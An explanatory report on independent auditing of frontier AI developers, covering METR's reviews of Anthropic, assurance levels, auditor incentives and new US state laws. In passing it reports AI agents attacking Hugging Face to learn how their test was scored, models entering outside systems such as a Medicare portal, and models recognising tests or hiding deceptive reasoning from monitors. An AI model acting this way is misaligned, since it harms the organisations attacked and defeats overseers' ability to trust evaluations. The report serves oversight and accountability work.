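An auditor who sees a developer's private records can settle some claims that outsiders cannot check. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff. The report stated that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders could not test that, but Anthropic gave the non-profit METR more detail about the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question.

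That review took nine weeks, from 6 March until METR (2026) published it on 8 May. Auditors follow roughly the same steps each time. They settle the scope and criteria, get access, gather evidence and run tests. Then they show the developer their draft findings, consider its response and publish an opinion.

### Scope and criteria

The scope determines which risks and which parts of the company the auditor examines. METR reviewed only the report's section on models automating research and development (R&D), so a small team could finish in weeks. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research couldn't automate weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise to check it and did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, which left a gap in the argument.

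An audit with a narrow scope can also be accurate but misleading. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the main chatbot is well controlled and never look at a riskier internal system. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, which takes much longer and exposes more of its secrets.

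The auditor also needs criteria for judging what it finds. METR considered whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR itself agreed. It graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it affected the report's conclusion.

Auditors have no generally accepted set of criteria for assessing frontier AI developers. If they use the developer's own framework, the verdict will be clearer, but a weak framework may be easy to satisfy. If they write stricter criteria themselves, two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same company. Auditors who fix their criteria before seeing results can't adjust them to fit the findings, but they may find it harder to pursue something unexpected.

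### What each kind of access shows

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. A few developers had given government institutes more access for pre-release tests, including to internal documents and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The table shows what an auditor can learn from each kind of access.

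| Access | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the released product responds to the auditor's own tests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | The worst a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work |
| Model internals | Whether the model performs below its real ability in tests | What the company does about the result |
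| Training, testing and computing logs | Whether the developer ran the tests it described, and whether it left out bad results or whole training runs | Anything nobody logged |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Board papers and other decision records | What managers knew when they approved a release | Conversations nobody wrote down |

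An auditor with access only to the public interface might repeat the hypothetical developer's test and get a score similar to the reported 12 out of 40. An auditor with inside access would also find the later run that scored 26 in the testing logs, and might learn from the board papers whether the managers who approved the release had seen that score.

Each additional kind of access increases the harm a leak could do to the developer. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably insist that auditors work on its premises and on its computers. That would give the auditors less privacy from the company they are examining.

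Interviews also depend on staff feeling free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more guarded with an auditor.

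### Gathering evidence

The quickest way to get evidence is to ask the company, but the auditor then depends on the answers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Before publication, METR examined drafts and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions.

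One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception or cheating. Such a penalty might teach a model to leave the reasoning out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its own report.

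METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the answers, which is mildly reassuring. Even with inside access, METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

### Choosing what to test

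An auditor has to decide whether to check the developer's tests or run different ones. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, divides outside assessments by function. Confirmation means checking the developer's work, and robustness means testing the same claim by other methods. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, which may improve its tests but doesn't verify them.

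An assessor can confirm a result by rerunning the test, reviewing its design, or following the reasoning from the result to the conclusion. Rerunning a test can expose coding and scoring errors, but it is expensive and repeats any flaw in the design. A design review can catch such a flaw but miss errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

METR found several flaws in the design of Anthropic's staff survey. The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1 per cent.

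Five of the 16 respondents at first gave other answers. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged the results towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these respondents, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

Auditors can also design poor tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has criticised tests for "scheming", which is when a model secretly does things its developers don't want. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. If a model misbehaves when threatened with replacement, for example, testers should also run the scenario without the threat. Otherwise they can't tell whether the threat made a difference.

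Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. In the invented developer's case, an auditor who reruns the original test might confirm the score of 12, while rerunning it with better tools might produce a 26. A compliance reviewer would find out who knew about the 26 before launch and why the release went ahead despite the limit of 20.

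Compliance reviews are the most direct check on whether a company kept its promises, but they can't make up for weak promises. If the framework set no limit, the developer could release a model that solved all 40 tasks and still comply.

### Draft findings, response and published opinion

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. At this stage the developer can correct the auditor's mistakes and fix its own, but readers may never learn how weak the developer's first version was. An earlier draft of the 2025 pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

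METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing two reviews. One assessed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the first.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. A summary that mentions only METR's agreement omits its criticism of the evidence, which is the more useful part of the opinion.

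METR based its agreement on its own test results and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. The second kind of evidence is sensible, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic could also veto publication, but it did not do so and made no redactions. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. Even so, an auditor that knows the company can block publication has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has said it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

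For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence about the risks of the AI agents the companies use themselves. According to METR (2026), each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Every audit with redactions should include a statement like this, because readers can then learn whether the missing text matters without seeing it.

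### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
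| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
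| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor's wording should match the assurance level of the audit. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor could report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. It would need AAL-3 access to report that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

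Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already work at that level. They count METR's 2025 review among the first examples. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, though the lowest level is not a favorable rating for its review.

Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, because auditors at that level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

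The recommendation therefore depends partly on what is feasible, and AAL-2 may not be enough for every purpose. If the United States and China agreed to limit certain kinds of training, neither would want to rely on an audit that could miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 for such agreements.

### What evaluators have seen inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company can follow a question from one record to the next without waiting for the company to answer each time. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They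 worked on OpenAI's computers, accompanied by OpenAI staff.

The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators were not free to disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

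METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several vulnerabilities. Since one or two people could find new problems in three weeks, outsiders had probably barely tested these systems before. The findings don't show how many weaknesses remain.

METR and Redwood also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see the effects on its own systems, but judging why the agents attacked required reading their messages and reasoning. By early October METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's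 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that their account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

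Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

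This is much more than AAL-1 access but less than AAL-3 access, because the exclusions prevent METR from examining everything. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
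| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Limited to that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
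| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Several of these projects could produce valuable results, but they involve far less access than OpenAI promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the evaluators can't read staff messages on Slack and can talk only to certain people. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's work seems to supplement OpenAI's work more than verify it.

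Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken claims. But if a manager overruled a safety team in a conversation that nobody wrote down, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

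### Attested evaluation

Even an auditor with inside access may have to trust that the developer ran the agreed test on the agreed model. Attested evaluation uses secure hardware to prove that it did.

1. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the test, into a sealed area of a computer chip that the machine's owner can't read or change.
2. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the model and another of the test. Changing even one number in the model would produce a different fingerprint.
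3. The chip runs the test and signs the fingerprints and the score with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, then compare the fingerprints with those of the stated model and test.

Running an evaluation on secure chips can hide the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, so the developer can't train its next model on those questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems outside normal production.

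An attested result can still be misleading. The hypothetical developer could publish a genuine certificate for the score of 12 and withhold the one for the score of 26. Requiring developers to register every run in advance would make this harder, if someone could detect unregistered runs.

The certificate also would not show whether the 40 tasks measure danger well, or whether customers are using the model with that fingerprint. Proving the second point would require the servers that run the public product to produce fingerprints too. The method works only if nobody has tampered with the chip, and at AAL-4 auditors would take sample chips apart to check.

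### Keeping an opinion up to date

Even a sound opinion can soon be out of date. METR's review of the February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed when the review came out. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report and published the results in October and November, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

A developer can make a conclusion last longer by stating which later models it covers. Anthropic did this in its 2025 pilot report, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within the stated limits. METR needed redacted information to reach that view, so outsiders could not have checked it.

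Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors might review the company's management once or twice a year and training runs and releases as they happen, while software monitors the public product continuously. This would keep the auditors' opinions current, but it requires access that lasts much longer than a six-week or four-month project.

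### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR considered this a significant weakness in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. Anthropic had argued that a model hiding bad motives would have to reason about how to do so, and that monitors would see this in its written reasoning. METR thought that recognising a test might be too simple to require any written reasoning.

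METR still judged the overall risk low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so later auditors can't simply reuse it.

Auditors can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real work, or study its internals for signs that it is holding back. They can also examine what models do in real use. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess whether models have attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they may not include misconduct that the monitoring system missed.

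### Too few auditors

METR published ten checks of AI developers or their models between March and early November 2026, counting work listed in its *Updates* and *Featured Research*. It also has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, the public could be wrong about several companies at once.

Money alone won't quickly increase the supply of auditors. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. But few people have the necessary combination of skills in AI, security and auditing, and many of those who do own shares in AI companies. According to Reuters, developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make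 each evaluator available to fewer companies.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of an audit, and that academics and graduate students could train to do some of the work. This would let more people take part, but the lead auditor would have to make sure that their assignments together covered the whole audit. Demand for audits will rise when the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

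## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor who hopes a company will hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

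Of the 473 plants in the sample, 240 stayed in the ordinary system. The other 233 received a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the readings at some of these plants without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The engineers also took readings at plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare both groups of audit reports with measurements that neither the plants nor the auditors controlled.

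In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it wasn't.

Pollution from plants in the new system also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. If plants' readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The change was modest, but it came from altering how auditors were hired, without changing the pollution limits.

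Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so dishonest people were not the main problem. However, Duflo and colleagues changed auditor selection, payment and rechecking together, so their main comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost the auditor $4 million in later fees, even if the contract guarantees payment for the first report whatever it concludes.

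Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs interchangeable auditors. If only three teams are qualified, and one already works for a competitor and another has no expertise in biology, only one is left to assign. A regulator could still choose the auditor itself, or appoint one for several years so that the developer couldn't drop it after a bad report.

Rechecking works for some AI claims. The hypothetical developer reported that its model solved 12 of 40 dangerous tasks, and another team with the same access could rerun those tasks. Rechecking works less well for judgements, such as whether the model would give an attacker much help. Paying the auditor a bonus for matching the other team's judgement would encourage it to guess what that team will say.

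Paying auditors from a central pool is the easiest part to adopt. Five developers could each pay $1.2 million into a fund, which would cover five audits at $1 million each and leave $1 million for repeating parts of them. The developers would still bear the cost, but none would pay its auditor directly.

Truthful audits may also change companies' behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The state's regulator could order a plant to close, so the owners of the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an accurate reading. A large AI developer has much less to fear from a fine of $1 million.

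### Five ways to appoint an auditor

The table shows the usual arrangement under each model. Contracts and laws can change the details.

| Model | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who sees the report | Who is liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer first; others may get a redacted copy | Developer for its own breaches; auditor under its contract and general law |
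| Auditor licensed by the state | Developer, from a register | Developer | Developer; the state can also withdraw the licence | Developer; others if the law requires it | As above, and the auditor can lose its licence |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government; in a voluntary scheme, the developer can refuse access | Government and developer | Rarely anyone in court; ministers answer for it politically |
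| Funded non-profit | Developer and non-profit, by agreement | Donors | Developer can end access; donors can end funding | Whoever the agreement allows | Mainly the non-profit's reputation |
| Insurer | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer; the developer can change insurer | Insurer and developer | Insurer pays covered claims |

Licensing screens out incompetent and openly dishonest auditors, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's ordinary environmental audit system had the same weakness, because industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors.

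A government institute doesn't need the developer's fees, but governments have their own interests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. According to Newsday (2026), he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The public also can't judge how rigorous the vetting is, because the framework for these reviews is confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

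Non-profits can depend on developers even when donors pay their staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR ran the analysis on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. Neither fact makes its findings wrong, but METR would have been easier to trust if it had paid for its own computing power or used a competitor's model.

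An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. This incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a model causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears 5 per cent of the cost, so it has little financial reason to investigate the risk of the worst disasters thoroughly.

### The annual audit in Illinois

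Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The audit clause doesn't limit how long one auditor can stay, and it doesn't give officials a say in the choice.

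Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. But the developer can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes, which might make complicated findings difficult to document.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. It must also assess internal controls, describe the methods and evidence, name the staff who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

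The audit can't make up for a weak framework, but it covers the whole section of the law on frameworks and reports, including the ban on materially false or misleading safety statements. An auditor of the invented developer would therefore have reason to ask why the system card left out the run in which the model solved 26 tasks.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a copy it has redacted, and sends that copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep its permitted redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests. The legislature therefore seems to have expected officials to obtain some, though the audit clause gives them no clear right to do so.

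Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a member of the public who spots a bad audit can complain but can't sue under it. The state may accept compliance with a federal rule instead, if that rule requires equivalent independent audits.

### California's designated and registered auditors

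California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither forces a developer to have an audit.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending a designation, so the first designations could come after that date.

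Under SB 813, a designated organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The bill does not require it to publish its findings about individual companies.

Applicants propose their own tests and methods. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write standards for judging the AI systems themselves, with a minimum tier for legal compliance and an advanced tier for better practice. Without common standards, readers may not be able to compare different organisations' verdicts.

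AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law must be registered. People can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

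The law includes several specific rules on independence:

- An auditor may not assess a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- Someone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit.
- Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- The auditor may not punish employees who report its breaches of the law to the authorities.

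Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped this ban, so an auditor's employee who wants to work for the developer can write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as it is finished.

The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including any material gaps in access. This would help readers tell an audit of the whole company from one based on a few documents. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited.

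Illinois developers must start hiring auditors a year before California's register has to open, and an auditor who checks compliance only with Illinois law wouldn't need to register in California.

### The White House accord and the companies' own plans

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent external check. The president called the approach "self-policing", and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,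 2026).

The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This criterion is weak if the designers' intentions are the problem. If a developer intended a model to answer detailed questions about pathogens, an auditor could confirm that it does so without considering whether it should answer them.

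Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force. Five days later, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Jay Clayton, who leads the group, has said it will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

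The clearest progress since then has come from contracts between the companies and evaluators. Anthropic announced contracts in October, and OpenAI signed contracts for narrower projects in November. Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the access. They have an interest in this arrangement because it lets them show openness while controlling who gets access.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, prefers state-approved auditors. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill. Fathom's proposal would make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant as an independent expert, but Fathom gains influence if other states copy the idea.

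Auditors have a commercial interest in the rules too. BABL AI, an auditing company, supported AB 1405, and its chief executive testified on the bill. The bill's register could raise standards, but it could also bring registered firms more customers. BABL AI's support is therefore weaker evidence for the register than support from someone who would have to pay for the audits.

### Whether an audit should protect a developer in court

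A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from legal liability if it meets a stated condition, which for AI could be passing an audit. The argument for one is that a voluntary audit costs money and may produce evidence that an injured person could use against the company, so few developers will volunteer without something in return. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting supports part of this argument, because in it people disclose more when they are penalised less for doing so.

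CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill lost the strong safe harbour it began with. That change would matter if a certified model gave someone dangerous instructions and a person hurt as a result sued the developer.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate |
| --- | --- |
| First proposal | The developer has a defence to liability if it shows that the model was certified at the time |
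| Later proposal | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person has to show otherwise |
| Law as enacted | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the enacted wording, a clean audit would be some evidence that the developer took care, but an audit that found a flaw the developer then ignored would help the injured person's case.

The main objection to the earlier versions is that they would have made the certificate valuable even if the audit was poor. If a developer expects certification to save it $50 million in damages, it will pay $1 million for an audit, but it will want the auditor most likely to approve the model. Auditors would then compete to be the most lenient. Under the second version, the injured person could try to show that the audit was poor, but this would be hard without access to the developer's records.

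A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting the legal protection an audit gives to the risks the auditor examined, and removing it if the developer withheld evidence. An audit of cyber risks would then be no defence to a claim about biological weapons. These limits are more complicated than a simple certificate, but a simple certificate would protect developers against claims about risks that nobody had checked.

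Some proposals offered protection from liability without requiring an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could still have qualified. Such a rule would give developers even more reason to make their self-reports look good, because the reports would help them qualify for protection in place of an audit.

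### Leniency, capture and cost

At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a register was premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, the chamber warned that registration without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its objection is sound. Being on the register could make a weak auditor look respectable, even though the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

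A supporter of the bill replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. Financial auditing developed standards over time, and AI auditing may need a register before anyone can compare auditors' work. But standards weren't enough to stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Rechecking a sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would expose leniency more directly than more professional rules would.

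Capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a particular danger here because so few people have the skills to audit AI companies. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, who could push for criteria that their employers already meet. But these engineers also know where a developer could hide a problem, and they have some reason to expose weaknesses at competing companies. Including them is sensible if the agency publishes who proposed each criterion and leaves the final decision to people with no stake in the companies.

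Cost is a weaker objection to Illinois's law, which requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost such a developer less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. A start-up earning $5 million would spend 6 per cent of its revenue on even the cheapest audit on the AI Assurance Levels scale, which costs $300,000. California spares small developers this expense by making audits voluntary, but large customers or insurers may demand them anyway. Small developers would then need cheaper audits limited to their riskiest products.

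### An independence test

When a developer announces an independent audit, a reader can look in the announcement, the contract terms or the auditor's own disclosures to find out who chose, paid and supervised the auditor.

1. Who chose the auditor, and could anyone outside the company reject the choice?
2. How much of the auditor's income comes from the developer, counting consulting work and free computing power? If losing this client would force the auditor to dismiss staff, the share is too large.
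3. Can the developer end the contract or withdraw access before the auditor publishes, and would the public find out?
4. Who set the scope, and can the auditor follow evidence beyond it?
5. Can the developer block or edit findings? If it can redact them, may the auditor say publicly that something important is missing?
6. Does anyone outside the company receive the full report?
7. Can the people doing the audit go straight to a job with the developer?
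8. Will someone else repeat any of the work, and what happens to the auditor if it was wrong?

The questions about dismissal and publication matter most. Readers who know that the developer paid for an audit can be more sceptical of a favourable result, but they can't account for a finding the developer secretly removed. If the announcement only names the auditor and calls it "independent", it is safest to treat the result as another claim by the developer until the auditor publishes the terms of the audit.

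## Finding what an AI disclosure leaves out

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on models that had misbehaved. The reports' subjects ranged from edited task summaries to files that agents had shared online, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. None covered a model's unauthorised entry into a data portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented that case by 12 August. A reader could have verified every sentence in the six reports without learning about the Medicare case.

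Finding an omission takes evidence from outside the report. In Iraq, for example, nuclear inspectors had images from other governments. For AI, that evidence is scattered among victims' logs, testing contractors' records, and chip suppliers' sales ledgers. Checkers can use it to look for undisclosed incidents, models that a company uses only internally, unpublished tests, and unreported training runs.

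### Four cases and how long they stayed hidden

In each of these cases, AI models in testing or training entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When victims or authorities heard | When the public heard | Who revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | Hugging Face detected the attack itself; it learned OpenAI's role around 20 July | Attack 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
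| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | — | 18 September | A testing contractor told Google; a newspaper's questions led Google to confirm it |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |

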